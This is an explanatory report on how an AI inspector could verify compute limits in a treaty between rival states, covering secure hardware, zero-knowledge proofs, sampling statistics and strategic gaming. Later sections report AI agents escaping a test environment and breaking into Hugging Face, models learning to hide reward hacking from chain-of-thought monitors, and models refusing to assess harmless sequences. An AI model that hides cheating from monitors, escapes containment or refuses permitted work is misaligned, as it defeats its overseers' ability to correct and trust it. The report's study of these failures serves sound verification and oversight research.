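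The inspection room needs a much stricter limit, because it contains a rival's computer that reads secret records. At the same rate, the name of a secret project would take less than a second to transmit, and Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter. But the room may need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre. Cankaya suggests the inspected state could insist on guards and inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

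### Proving the verdict with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof could make the rival's computer unnecessary. The inspected state would run the agreed model on its own machine and send out the verdict with a proof that this model produced it from the agreed prompt and records matching the hashes. Cankaya treats this as a second plan, for when the technology matures.

Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in running a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. If someone claims that C is the product of A and B, a checker can choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

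A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with n rows and columns, this takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the usual way takes n³. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p, as hours do on a clock, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Modern systems extend this kind of test to every step of the model. The prover commits to all the numbers before learning the random challenges, so the checker doesn't need to repeat the computation. In a system Solberg (2026) describes in *Sable*, a false proof would have roughly one chance in 10^31 of passing.

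Proofs used to be very slow to make. A system called zkLLM took about 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 processor to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Cankaya calculates that even this could be fast enough to audit a data centre's ordinary work by random sampling. One processor could make about 108 such proofs a day. If a fleet of 200,000 processors answered 17 billion requests a day and set aside 100 processors for proofs, those 100 could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen answers a day. If every proof succeeded, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to take about ten times as much computing.

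Newer systems are much faster. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that Anthropic released in November with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 processor. At that rate, it could make about 9,300 proofs a day for requests of 1,024 tokens. If none failed, they would rule out a share of bad answers above about 0.032%, which is close to what Cankaya's 100 processors could do. The comparison favours FlashProve somewhat, because its requests are half as long and its processor is newer.

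Making the proofs still takes 72 to 94 times as much processor time as running the model normally. A day's output from one processor would come to about 175 gigabytes, though an ordinary computer could check it all as it arrived. The field has moved quickly. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

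### What the new proofs still lack

FlashProve hides a company's model parameters, but anyone who checks a proof needs to have the question and the answer. This design doesn't suit an AI inspection, where both states may already have the model but the question contains the training records that the inspected state wants to hide. A suitable system would have to hide those records and also prove that they match the hashes.

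The second part looks practical. Solberg's figures for proving hashes suggest it would take about a twentieth of a second per megabyte. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal some information about the numbers inside the model as it reads, and those numbers depend on the records.

Length is another limit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and the engineers' notes on one training job could easily be longer. Sable can prove 16,384 tokens with a 32-billion-parameter model in 398 seconds. Asking the question 20 times, to see whether the answers differ, would take a little over two hours, which would be acceptable for a few suspicious jobs but not for thousands.

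These systems also prove a whole-number version of the model, which can behave differently from the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the first choices of FlashProve's whole-number model at every token. This mismatch would be a serious problem when auditing a data centre's ordinary work, because the data centre would have to switch to the whole-number version. It matters less for the inspector, because the two states could adopt that version from the start and run all their tests on it.

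Checking only a sample of the calculation is far faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM on a model with seven billion parameters. Its own method committed to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opened randomly chosen paths through the network. The guarantee is weaker, and the checker sees the values along each path, which could reveal something about secret records.

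The software can have faults too. Anthropic's team wrote a formal proof that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Help Net Security notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal proof and the running code all match. Infobae adds that the time taken to make a proof could leak information about the model, so this route has side channels as well. *FlashProve* also limits each commitment to a model to about 16 million requests. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a follow-up design, removes this limit but needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion parameters.

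It would be simpler to prove the size of a training run directly, without an AI inspector, but proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) certifies a model with 1.1 billion parameters in 53 seconds. It proves a single evaluation of the finished model, so the proving time doesn't grow with the number of training steps, but the proof also can't show how many operations the training used. Recent policy studies describe zero-knowledge proofs as promising but impractical for the largest training runs, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, who dispute this judgement.

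### A company audit and a treaty

The best choice depends on who could attack the machine.

| Method | Regulator auditing a company | Treaty between rival states |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with attestation | Usable now, if a cloud provider with no interest in the result hosts it | Too weak alone, because the host can reach the hardware |
| Computers that check one another | Probably more expensive than the secrets justify | The best fit among current designs, but nobody has built it |
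| Zero-knowledge proof | Affordable for short questions, once a system hides the company's records | Attractive for narrow questions, because no rival computer enters the building |

Two reports from 2025 assessed how ready this technology was for use in treaties. One, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, expected the work to take a few years. It thought the work could start quickly with enclaves, because leading AI chips already include them, and called for research into how well they resist the most sophisticated attackers. The 2025 attacks don't overturn this plan, because it already assumes that both states inspect the hardware and monitor it continuously, but they show how much the plan depends on that monitoring.

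In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) were more cautious about security features inside AI chips, pointing to untrusted suppliers and warning that states might have to replace insecure chips. Separate monitoring devices could be added to existing data centres, but Baker and colleagues expected that cheats could probably get around both the devices and the chip features until research had advanced substantially. Their list of unfinished work includes a small computing cluster that two rivals can physically secure together, which is essentially what Cankaya's inspection room requires.

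The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests running two systems in parallel, each trusted for a different reason. Two states could start with computers that check one another and later add proofs for the narrow question of whether two jobs are linked. To hide the three 40-day jobs, a cheat would then have to defeat both systems or keep the incriminating records from reaching them.

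## How can the inspector know it has been shown everything?

A verdict of "no violation" depends on two claims. The first is that the records the inspector read comply with the agreement. The second, called completeness, is that no relevant records are missing. An unrigged model in a secure machine supports only the first claim.

Suppose the inspected state hands over the records of the first 40-day job and leaves out the other two. The inspector finds a single run of 3.5 × 10^25 operations and reports "no violation". Nobody has tampered with the model or the machine, and the verdict is correct for the records the inspector received. A zero-knowledge proof of the verdict would also be valid.

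Baker and colleagues divide the second claim into two tasks. States have to account for everything that known data centres computed, and find out whether anyone has a hidden data centre or a large number of chips scattered over many places.

### Capturing evidence before anyone can edit it

If the inspected state writes its own records, it can leave things out. In Cankaya's design, the evidence comes from the network cables instead. The two states draw a boundary around a group of chips and check that data can cross it only through known cables. On each cable, an optical splitter sends a copy of the light to a tap, a simple device with circuits that nobody can reprogram. The tap cuts the traffic into pieces, signs a hash of each piece and immediately sends the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspected state stores the traffic for the later random checks.

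A state that hashed its own records could forge a record before hashing it. The tap prevents this by hashing the traffic as it passes. If someone unplugs the tap, the hashes stop arriving and the inspecting state notices.

The inspected state must also protect its stored copy, including from its own software, because a missing record counts as a failure. METR's *Updates*, a list of posts by a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, includes an October 2026 warning that AI systems may cover up evidence of their misbehaviour. METR recommends protecting monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems.

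Training is harder to record than everyday use. A few hundred chips that answer users' questions fit inside a small boundary, and the text they send and receive uses little bandwidth. The 20,000 chips in a training run constantly exchange numbers over internal links that carry far more data. The states could draw the boundary around the whole cluster, or tap the internal links and record the traffic only at random moments. For the three 40-day jobs, the links to storage matter most, because the second job had to load the file that the first one saved.

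### Idle chips and spare memory

Taps record only what crosses the boundary. A cluster could do undeclared work inside it and keep the results in its own memory.

A memory challenge is a timed test of what a server has in its memory. The inspecting state fills the memory with random numbers, which can't be compressed, and then asks for the numbers at random positions. A server can read its own memory in about a tenth of a microsecond, but fetching a number from another server takes one or two microseconds. If a server has secretly kept a tenth of its memory for a hidden model, 30 random requests have a 96% chance of hitting the missing part. However, filling the memory interrupts whatever the server was doing. Cankaya estimates that it would take tens of minutes for a group of a few hundred chips, and hours if the test includes their disks.

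The states can also compare a cluster's computing capacity with the computation its declared jobs used. The example cluster can perform 1.04 × 10^26 operations in 120 days. If the inspected state declares only the first job, it has accounted for a third of those operations. Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors such as power meters to estimate the true total. If the meters show a full load for all 120 days, undeclared jobs used the other two thirds.

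This comparison gets harder as the number of chips grows. A fleet of 200,000 such chips can perform about 3.2 × 10^27 operations a year, so a run of 10^26 operations is about 3% of the total and could be smaller than the measurement error. A cheat could also claim that the declared jobs ran inefficiently, which would be hard to dismiss because training usually leaves much of a chip's capacity unused. Baker and colleagues list predicting a job's efficiency and power draw as an unsolved problem.

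### What 300 clean checks prove

Random checks also put a limit on how much cheating a clean result could have missed. Setting the chance that n checks all miss, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives the largest violating share p that remains plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. After 300 clean checks, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the records break the rules.

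| Clean checks | Violating share is below (95% confidence) | Chance of finding a single bad record among 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 10% |

The last column is the problem, because a serious violation may involve only one record. Suppose the inspected state runs the first two jobs openly, then copies the saved parameters to a hidden site and finishes the training there. A model with 400 billion parameters of four bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second cable can carry in 16 seconds. If the inspecting state checks 300 random seconds of traffic in a 90-day quarter, its chance of catching the transfer is about 0.06%. The states would do better to check every large outgoing transfer.

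The chance of catching a large run also depends on what the inspecting state samples. If a data centre ran 1,000 jobs and the state picks 300 of them at random, an enormous run has a 30% chance of being picked, the same as a five-minute test. If the state picks random chip-hours instead, larger runs are more likely to be picked. Even in the fleet of 200,000 chips, 300 random chip-hours would almost certainly include one from a run of 10^26 operations. But each of the three 40-day jobs looks lawful alone, so the inspector would also need the records of every earlier job whose parameters the sampled job inherited.

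Even if the inspector recognises every bad record it reads, the limit applies only to the set of records it sampled from. If a hidden cluster does a tenth of a state's computing, the inspector learns nothing about it from a million clean checks at the declared clusters.

### Hidden sites

Cankaya leaves hidden data centres out of the design and considers them more a political problem than a technical one. Baker and colleagues include them and propose six largely independent layers of verification, each meant to be sufficient if states implement it fully. One layer uses features inside AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people. Satellite images, financial audits and information from data centre suppliers supplement these layers but are less robust.

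One approach is to track every chip from the factory to a declared data centre and check that it stays there. The count would have to be very accurate. If a state owns a million AI chips and lists 2% of them as broken, lost or in transit, those chips would be enough to build a 20,000-chip cluster.

The cluster's electricity use is harder to hide than its chips. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the cluster would draw 30 megawatts, as much as roughly 25,000 American homes. Satellite images might show the power lines and cooling equipment. But a cheat could put the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, or divide them among ten buildings that draw three megawatts each.

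The people who build and run a hidden site may report it. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% with 200 people, but only 18% with 20. The real chances could be lower, because the state would choose loyal staff and could use fewer of them if AI systems did more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Interviews can also fail, because some people can lie without being caught.

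National intelligence agencies can look for hidden sites without the other state's permission. But their findings are harder for third parties to verify, and a government that learned of a site from a spy might be unable to prove the site exists without exposing the spy.

Weak sources of evidence are still useful together. If chip counts, satellites and whistleblowers each had an independent 50% chance of exposing an undeclared site, it would escape all three only one time in eight. That might be enough to deter cheating. An AI inspector could help analyse satellite images or shipping records, but its access to the declared data centres wouldn't improve these odds much.

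### Forged feeds and staged sites

Even a connected sensor can send false data. The Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, recorded normal readings from Iran's uranium centrifuges and replayed them to the operators while it damaged the machines. An inspected state could do the same with a camera, replaying footage of a quiet day while workers installed more chips. It could also wire a power meter to the wrong circuit or fabricate an entire archive of computing jobs.

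Surprise tests make forging the inspector's data harder. The states could agree that the inspecting state may have a particular rack switched off for a minute at a moment it chooses. The lights on the camera feed, the power meter reading and the traffic at the tap should then all change together, so a forger would have to fake three matching signals in real time.

Forgery is harder to spot when the inspector sees only final answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated a developer who receives an auditor's question but reports the model's response to a different one. They trained detectors on 1,500 small models, varying how much of each model's internal activity the detector could see. Access to this activity was decisive, and the layers closest to the input helped most, presumably because they retain more detail about the question.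 The models were simple classifiers, so the result may not apply to large language models or cameras.

Somebody also has to check the equipment in person, as the human auditor does on return visits in the plan for the auditor in a box. In a data centre, visitors could compare the cables with the agreed plan, count the chips and test the sensors without reading any records. The inspected state would reveal much less than in a traditional inspection, though the visitors would still see its building.

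Visits on fixed dates would let a cheat disconnect a tap the day after one visit and reconnect it the day before the next. If visits come at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance of no visit during a 120-day run is only about 2%. Inspection results also go out of date quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate conclusion about an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those change.

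### How much access does an assessor need?

Outside auditors of AI companies also struggle to know whether they have been shown everything, even though the companies usually cooperate. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the highest, they can rule out any deception large enough to matter. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

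One recent investigation fell far short of the highest level. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven pre-agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

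On 14 October 2026, METR proposed what developers should let an assessor examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* divides the work into three analyses:

- **Alignment.** The assessor studies incidents inside the company and asks whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour.
- **Control.** The assessor asks whether the company's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
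- **AI R&D acceleration.** The assessor measures how much automation is speeding up the growth of the company's AI capabilities.

The alignment analysis deals with a problem that complete records can't solve. A company could hand over every record it has, and they could still look reassuring because training had taught the model to hide signs of trouble.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR also wants private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. Private interviews are especially useful for checking that nothing has been left out, because employees may know about records an outsider wouldn't think to request.

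The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. NDTV reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute.

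Two reviews of the same company report show how much an inspector's access and freedom to publish can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they worked under an older arrangement that let Anthropic block publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also used extensive other non-public data. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

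OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will list the questions it couldn't assess, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

A state is very unlikely to give a rival's staff desks and passwords, but it could accept the rule about disclosing gaps. Under Cankaya's design, a state fails if it withholds even one requested record. A softer rule would let the state withhold a few especially sensitive records. The inspector would report how many were missing and count each as a violation. If three of 300 were missing and the rest showed no violations, the inspecting state could be 95% confident that the share of records with violations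 was below about 2.6%, compared with 1% if none were missing.

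## How will inspected parties adapt to an inspector they know?

Two rival states will trust an AI inspector only if each can test its own copy for bias and backdoors. But a state that plans to cheat can privately run its copy on records it has prepared, see the verdict, and revise the records. The other state can't easily object, because this looks the same as honest testing.

Suppose any one way of disguising the three 40-day jobs has a 1% chance of fooling the inspector. A state that had to try its disguise in a real inspection would almost certainly fail, but a state with a copy of the inspector could test 1,000 disguises at no risk. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would work is 99.996% (1 − 0.99^1000). Keeping the inspector secret would prevent this testing, but then neither state would have much reason to believe the verdicts.

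### Three ways to respond

A state that knows how the inspector works might comply, by declaring its run in time or keeping it below 10^26 operations. It might instead continue the undeclared run and change the records to look lawful. Or it might switch to something the rule doesn't cover, such as distillation, which the specification counts as a separate run.

The inspecting state would receive "no violation" in all three cases. If alarms stopped soon after the inspected state got its copy, the inspecting state couldn't tell from the verdicts whether the treaty or the disguises were working. A better inspector would help against altered records but not against distillation, where the verdict is already correct. To prevent distillation, the states would have to amend the rule.

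### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen designed diesel vehicles to meet emissions limits only while they were being tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software that detected emissions tests. The software ran the full emissions controls during a test and cut them back in normal driving, when some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

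The software worked because the test was predictable. Automotive Fleet reports that engineers designed the software to distinguish the standard US test, run on rollers in a laboratory, from driving on a road. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame the standard form of the tests and regulators for treating the car as a black box, measuring only what came out of the tailpipe. But manufacturers need to know what they have to pass, and regulators need results they can compare, so there were good reasons for a public, standard test.

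Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by testing cars on the road, as Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press. Volkswagen denied using a defeat device, then admitted it in September 2015. The Los Angeles Times (2017) put the total cost to the company at about $21 billion, or roughly $36,000 per car.

The road tests measured the conduct itself, in conditions the software didn't recognise as a test. The nearest equivalents for a training run are power meters and chip counts, which don't depend on what anyone writes. An AI inspector has an advantage over the laboratory test because it reads records of ordinary work, which leaves the inspected state no separate test to recognise. But the people who may be cheating write some of those records.

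### When does a disguise pay?

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) introduces it with the example of a school that wants to admit children who will do well. The number of books in a child's home is a good predictor, but once parents know that the school counts books, they can buy many books without reading them.

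Their model is a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). The Contestant starts with features x and, after seeing f, may change them to y at a cost c(x, y). The Contestant chooses the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2 to the Contestant, so it changes its features only if it can reach acceptance for less than 2. The Jury wants to classify the original x correctly, and has to choose f with the Contestant's reply in mind.

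An inspector can set a stricter threshold to offset the manipulation it expects. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the Jury wants to accept scores of 50 or more and gets perfect accuracy by demanding 52. Suppose an inspected state would find it worthwhile to understate a run in its records by up to 10%, but no more. An inspector that raised an alarm at a recorded 9 × 10^25 operations would catch every undeclared run above the real limit of 10^26. It would also flag an honest state's undeclared run of 9.5 × 10^25, so honest states would have to declare runs that the treaty allows them to keep private.

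To set such a threshold, the states need to know what a disguise costs. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for costs of the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

The extra books are an example, because their cost is just the difference in price between the two collections. With more complicated costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is hard to find even a classifier that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, however, and two states could accept a good inspector that was not the best possible.

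The model is more useful for deciding which evidence the inspector should rely on. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where it beat a standard classifier even with a small amount of gaming. They took into account that some changes hurt the spammer, such as removing a link to malware, which defeats the purpose of the message. A state can easily rewrite engineers' notes, but it can't finish the run without the electricity and chip time, so the verdict should depend on those wherever possible.

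Their model also treats every change as gaming. But a state changes its records when it declares its run, and the treaty exists to encourage that change.

### How often to inspect

A state must also consider what happens if its disguise fails. Let g be its gain from undetected cheating, b its loss if an inspection exposes the cheating, d the chance that an inspection detects it, and r the chance that the inspecting state inspects at all. If compliance is worth zero, cheating is worth on average

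(1 − rd)g − rdb

Cheating stops paying when this reaches zero, at an inspection rate of

r = g / [d(g + b)]

With g = 1, b = 9 and d = 0.8, the inspecting state would have to inspect 12.5% of cases, or one in eight. Rehearsal lowers d, which raises the required rate.

| Chance that an inspection detects cheating (d) | Required inspection rate with b = 9 | Required inspection rate with b = 19 |
|---|---|---|
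| 80% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
| 40% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% |
| 5% | Impossible | 100% |

With b at 9, even inspecting everything isn't enough once d falls below 10%. Volkswagen was in this position for years. The standard test had almost no chance of detecting the software, so running it more often would have made little difference, and the company may never have expected to pay a penalty.

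If preparing the disguise uses up m of the gain, the required rate falls to (g − m) / [d(g + b)]. A disguise that halves d from 0.8 to 0.4 but uses up half the gain leaves the rate at 12.5%. Practising on a copy takes little effort, so m may be small.

The inspecting state also has to commit to an inspection rate in advance. If inspections deter all cheating, they look like a waste of money, but cutting them back makes cheating profitable again.

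### What happens when models train against a monitor

AI developers have tested a similar situation, with a model in place of the inspected state. A second model, called a monitor, reads the first model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of cheating, and training penalises whatever the monitor flags. OpenAI studied this setup in March 2025. Zhou and Tao (2026) summarise the result in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, writing that the penalty can suppress visible evidence of cheating faster than it suppresses the cheating itself.

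Zhou and Tao's own experiment shows that a monitor can give low suspicion scores to a model that often cheats. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to write programs, and rewarded it for passing a test it could see. Hidden tests then checked whether the programs worked. With two of their monitors, the median suspicion score ended at zero in every run, yet the share of cheating answers ranged from under a tenth to over nine tenths. Runs that differed only in their random numbers ended near both extremes. The monitors were mediocre to begin with and each had only three runs, so the exact range matters less than the score's failure to distinguish runs with little cheating from runs with a lot.

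A third monitor passed its preliminary test but gave no useful signal in training, because the training software read it at a different point in the text than the test had. Two states should therefore certify their inspector in the exact configuration they will use.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model out of hiding its cheating. They first trained a model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor, and chose a version that concealed its cheating well. It cheated in 86.3% of cases, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheats. They then trained it further, rewarding reasoning that told a reader who had the question more about the answer. They also limited how much the model could change the answer it gave after the same reasoning, which discourages it from reasoning in a private code. Cheating fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4%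 of the remaining cheats while wrongly flagging 3.9% of the other answers. Without the limit, the monitor caught 54.5% of cheats but wrongly flagged 20.1% of the other answers.

In the inspection game with b at 9, raising d from 1.4% to 37.4% would reduce the required inspection rate from an impossible level to about 27%. But this remedy involves retraining the monitored party, and an inspecting state can't retrain its rival.

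Ordinary training seems to do less harm than direct pressure on a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two large training runs that didn't penalise the reasoning, and found no meaningful loss in how well a monitor could predict the models' behaviour. But developers can apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that automated graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during training, despite a company policy against it. The company found no clear harm.

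In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research mostly agreed with the paper, but pointed out that a model could have stopped mentioning something rare and alarming without any change in its average score. It added that Anthropic had made a similar grading mistake in 8% of training episodes for three models.

These accidents suggest that an inspected state could conceal violations without anyone deciding to. If a laboratory rewarded its AI agents for work that passed inspection, the agents might learn to write records that pass. The treaty could forbid developers from using the inspector's verdicts in training, though it would be hard to check what they did with a private copy of the inspector.

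A government is a more capable opponent than the small models in these experiments, because it can plan its disguise. Defences that work well against a fixed set of attacks usually do much worse against attackers who have studied the defences.

### Drawing the inspector at random

The states could approve several models and jointly draw one at random for each inspection, after the inspected state has committed to its records. Suppose there are five models, each of which normally detects a violation 80% of the time, and a disguise fools four of them. Each inspection still has a 16% chance of catching the violation. Over ten inspections, the chance of catching it at least once is about 83%, if the draws and errors are independent. That is a substantial risk for a covert cheater, who has to escape detection every time.

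Choosing the inspector at random from five models lets both sides examine all of them, so this remedy reduces trust the least. But a state could rehearse against all five, and because models share many of their errors, a disguise that fools one is likely to fool others. The states would also have to vet five models for backdoors, and a rigged one would decide a fifth of the inspections.

### Keeping part of the inspector secret

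After the Volkswagen scandal, the EPA made its tests less predictable. Bunker (2015), in *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing*, warned manufacturers that, in addition to the standard tests, the agency might test any vehicle in conditions that drivers could reasonably expect in normal use. Good Morning America quoted Chris Grundler, an EPA official, as saying, "We aren't going to tell them what these tests are."

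A regulator can say this to a company, but a state would probably not accept it from a rival. Still, the letter gave the range of possible tests and kept only the selection secret, which suggests a compromise.

Each state could likewise add its own secret filter to the shared inspector to flag manipulated records. The inspected state couldn't test its manipulations against a filter it had never seen, but it also couldn't check whether the filter was rigged, and a rigged filter could leak secrets through its flags.

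The states could limit the damage by using a filter only to trigger second examinations, not to declare violations, and by capping the number it can trigger. They could also require the owner to hand over the filter's hash at the start and reveal the filter a year later, when a new one replaces it. The inspected state could then run the old filter on its own records to check whether the flags were genuine. The filter would need to be replaced regularly anyway. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because details leak and outsiders can learn how a classifier works from its decisions.

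### Penalties for attempted manipulation

The treaty could make any attempt to manipulate the inspector a violation in itself, even if the underlying training run was lawful. Similarly, in the Volkswagen case, the US Justice Department charged the company with obstruction of justice for destroying documents, separately from the emissions fraud. A heavier penalty can also compensate for a weaker inspector. In the table, raising b from 9 to 19 brings the required rate back to 12.5% after rehearsal has halved d.

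This remedy doesn't require either state to hide anything, but the states would have to agree on what counts as an attempt. Engineers write strange notes for innocent reasons, and a laboratory that studies attacks on AI models will have many of them. If an odd sentence could bring a severe penalty, an honest state might cut its records to the minimum, leaving the inspector less to read. The states could reserve the penalty for cases with evidence of intent, such as messages that discuss how to mislead the inspector. That would protect honest engineers, but a careful cheat would leave no such messages.

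### Reading old records with new software

If the inspected state must keep its records for years, and the inspecting state holds their hashes, later software can examine the records again. A state that cheats then has to hide the violation from every future inspector as well as today's. It can rehearse against today's inspector, but not against one that nobody has built yet.

Similarly, *How They Did It* describes new methods for automatically finding known defeat devices in car software. A search of about 900 versions of engine software found potential defeat devices in more than 400 of them, spanning eight years. The old software still existed, and by then researchers knew what to look for.

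Suppose a new inspector re-examines the states' records each year, and each one has an independent 25% chance of detecting an old disguise. The chance of exposure over five years is 76%. However, a state that expected to leave the treaty after two years would face only a 44% chance, and the discovery might come long after it had finished and used the forbidden model.

The inspected state would also have to store its most sensitive records for longer, which would give thieves more time to steal them. It would want a guarantee that newer software will answer only the original question, under the definitions that applied when the work took place. Otherwise a rival could use each new model to search years of files for something else. The states would need to agree in advance who may introduce newer software, because a state that could do so alone could pick a model that finds violations everywhere.

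## How often would the inspector be wrong, and what happens after an alarm?

No treaty has relied on an AI inspector, so nobody has measured how often one would be wrong. The nearest evidence comes from AI systems that look for misuse, hidden behaviour or broken rules in other settings. Their false-alarm rates range from one in 2,000 to more than one in three, and the lowest rates come from the easiest material.

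### Error rates measured in 2025 and 2026

Misuse classifiers are models that screen conversations with a chatbot and block requests for help with, for example, chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's newer system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic. Its predecessor's rate was 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the 0.05% as the share of all traffic that was flagged, so it may include a few correct refusals. In the newer system, a detector that uses very little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier, which makes the decision. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness.

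Like a treaty inspector, this system reads an enormous number of records, nearly all of them innocent. But most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with weapons, while every record in a treaty inspection would concern large computing jobs. Harder material can raise the error rate a lot. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the earlier system, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.50% on ordinary chemistry questions and 26.05% on expert-level ones. Larger classifiers generally did better, so some of these errors should disappear as models improve. The error rate also depends on how strict the safeguards are. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic blocks Fable 5 on cyber, biology, chemistry*, Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards on a later model stricter than ideal, and estimated that they wrongly intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

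A model may also decline to judge. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three models to screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either. A refusal is some evidence of a toxin, since Sonnet and Opus refused toxins more often, but it isn't a finding. The two states would have to decide in advance how to count refusals, because an inspector's safety training might stop it from reading a weapons laboratory's notes.

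Automated auditing agents are closer to the investigating auditor that Forethought proposed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit it. An agent running on a small model then questioned each of them and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of its investigations, or 58.0% with the best additional tool. Some tools made the agent worse by sending it after false leads. Because the models were trained to hide something, as a cheating state would, this is a better comparison than chatbot traffic. But no state would accept an accusation that was one of ten guesses, and since all 56 models had a hidden behaviour, the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would accuse a clean one.

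People do poorly at related work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) gave human auditors AI help. The auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged research and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest research.

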